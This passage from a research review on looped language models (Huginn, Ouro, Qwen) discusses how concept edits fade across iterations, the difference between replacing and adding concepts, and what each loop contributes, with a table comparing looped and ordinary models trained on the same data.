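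The edits have a short reach for two reasons. A lens direction is valid only near its own target, so an edit made with it soon stops representing the intended concept. Huginn also keeps recomputing the concept from the prompt, which Wang and Reid tested by changing the prompt information that re-enters at each iteration, without editing the state directly.

When they cut this information to a quarter of its strength or less, Huginn lost its original answer on all eight prompts, even if the cut began only four iterations before the end. This test could mislead in the same way as zero ablation, because the model never received such weak input in training. Their other test avoids this problem by substituting the information from another real prompt that differed by one word. Huginn then gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, including those where the substitution began at iteration 12.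 The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one came close to first place within about four.

Huginn behaves much like the rule $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x$, in which a change to the state $h$ fades over the iterations and the state comes to reflect any change to the input $x$. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) measured the factor corresponding to 0.5 in ordinary models converted into looped ones. It was 0.48 for a Llama model and 0.52 for OLMo-2, which would leave about a quarter of a change to the state after two iterations. This calculation ignores the nonlinear part of each update, and Blayney and colleagues warn that it doesn't strictly apply to Huginn, which rescales its residual stream.

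In Huginn, the two layers that run before the loop can influence every iteration, because their output is fed into each one. But the early iterations have little lasting influence of their own, even though they run directly after those layers.

### Replacing a concept and adding one

Huginn gave opposite results on two tests that seem alike. In one, Wang and Reid replaced a concept that the model had computed and was about to name. The new concept appeared among Huginn's five most likely next words in 124 of 126 trials (98%), compared with 80% for Ouro and 69% for Qwen. In the other, they added a concept unrelated to what the model was computing and asked the model about it. None of the 97 concepts reached Huginn's 100 most likely next words, whatever the strength of the edit. Qwen failed as well, but in Ouro the added concept became the most likely word 31% of the time.

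Wang and Reid suggest that a model can report new content only if its training scores the output of every loop, as Ouro's does. That fits the three results, but the models also differ in size, data and whether the prompt re-enters. Wang and Reid replaced concepts at every token, including the one where the model answers, but added them only at the tokens of the user's instruction. An added concept therefore had to reach the final token through attention, which is harder than changing that token's state directly.

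The lens detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it misses information that isn't affecting the output at the time, such as a list of words that the model will need later. Fifty lens directions accounted for only 21.5% of the variation in Ouro's states, 10.2% in Huginn's and 4.3% in Qwen's, so the lens misses most of what passes from one iteration to the next. Wang and Reid got much the same results when they repeated the experiments on a version of Ouro with further training in reasoning, but that model isn't an independent case because it is derived from Ouro.

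### What each iteration contributes

Late iterations mostly refine a prediction, as late layers do in Llama 3.1 70B. Olszowiec and colleagues examined eight looped models at every iteration. In six of them, 76–89% of the tokens in an answer had their final top prediction after the first iteration, and 73–88% of the total change in the probabilities came after the top prediction had settled. In Huginn, the top predictions for only 33% of tokens had settled after one iteration, and reaching 90% took 8 to 11 of 16 iterations.

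Extra loops can also make predictions less accurate. Ouro-1.4B was trained with four loops, and its accuracy at predicting the next token of a prompt was 60.5% at its highest and 58.0% after six loops.

It is uncertain whether harder questions need more iterations, just as it is uncertain whether they need more layers. Wang and Reid found that Ouro reached the answer "Paris" to an easy question by the end of loop 1 but did not settle on the sum of 47 and 38 until loop 4. Olszowiec and colleagues found that the top prediction changed about as often on easier competition problems as on harder ones. The first result comes from a few chosen prompts, and the second averages over all the tokens of long answers, which Curth and colleagues identified as a weakness in studies of layers.

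It is easier to see what each iteration does in small models trained on a single task. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), models had to follow a chain of eight links. A model with eight iterations completed roughly one link in each, while a model with four completed several links in a single iteration. With sixteen iterations, two of three training runs still produced about one link per iteration and finished by the twelfth, leaving the rest idle. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) describes a model that followed one link per iteration on some inputs and two on others. The same weights can do different amounts of work depending on the state they receive, so an iteration's position in the sequence doesn't determine what it does.

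In larger models, each iteration often resembles a whole ordinary network. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely attention spreads over earlier tokens at each layer, which is one sign of the stages that Lad and colleagues, among others, have proposed. In Ouro, every loop repeated the pattern that a Llama model shows once over its full depth. In the converted models, the layers outside the loop handled the first and last stages, while the loop repeated the middle ones. Huginn's pattern matched no ordinary model the researchers knew of. A layer in Ouro can be early within its loop but late in the whole computation, and its position in one doesn't show how much influence it has in the other.

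Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, trained looped and ordinary models on the same data, which removes many of the differences between Ouro, Huginn and Qwen. All the models in this table have the same width:

| Model | Distinct layers | Layer runs | Simple reasoning tasks | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, run once | 4 | 4 | 16.6 | 10.4 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 4 | 24 | 33.8 | 15.1 |
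| 4 layers, a loop of 4 run four times, then 4 more | 12 | 24 | 39.9 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary model | 24 | 24 | 34.6 | 18.6 |

A model that ran four layers six times did almost as well on simple reasoning as one with 24 different layers, but it was worse at recalling facts, which seems to depend more on the number of distinct weights. Both looped models also relied more on their late layer runs than the ordinary model did. Their depth scores were higher, and their predictions kept improving until later. Depth-grown models, which gain layers during training, had shown the same pattern.

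Kapl and colleagues found that swapping layers in the middle of the network did much more damage to the model that consisted entirely of one loop than to the ordinary or depth-grown model. The model with separate layers before and after its loop tolerated swaps about as well as those two, so looping alone doesn't make the order of layers critical. In a fully looped model, the same four layers have to read the input, do the intermediate work and prepare the output. Kapl and colleagues suggest that grown models are more robust because they can learn separate layers for the two ends of the network.
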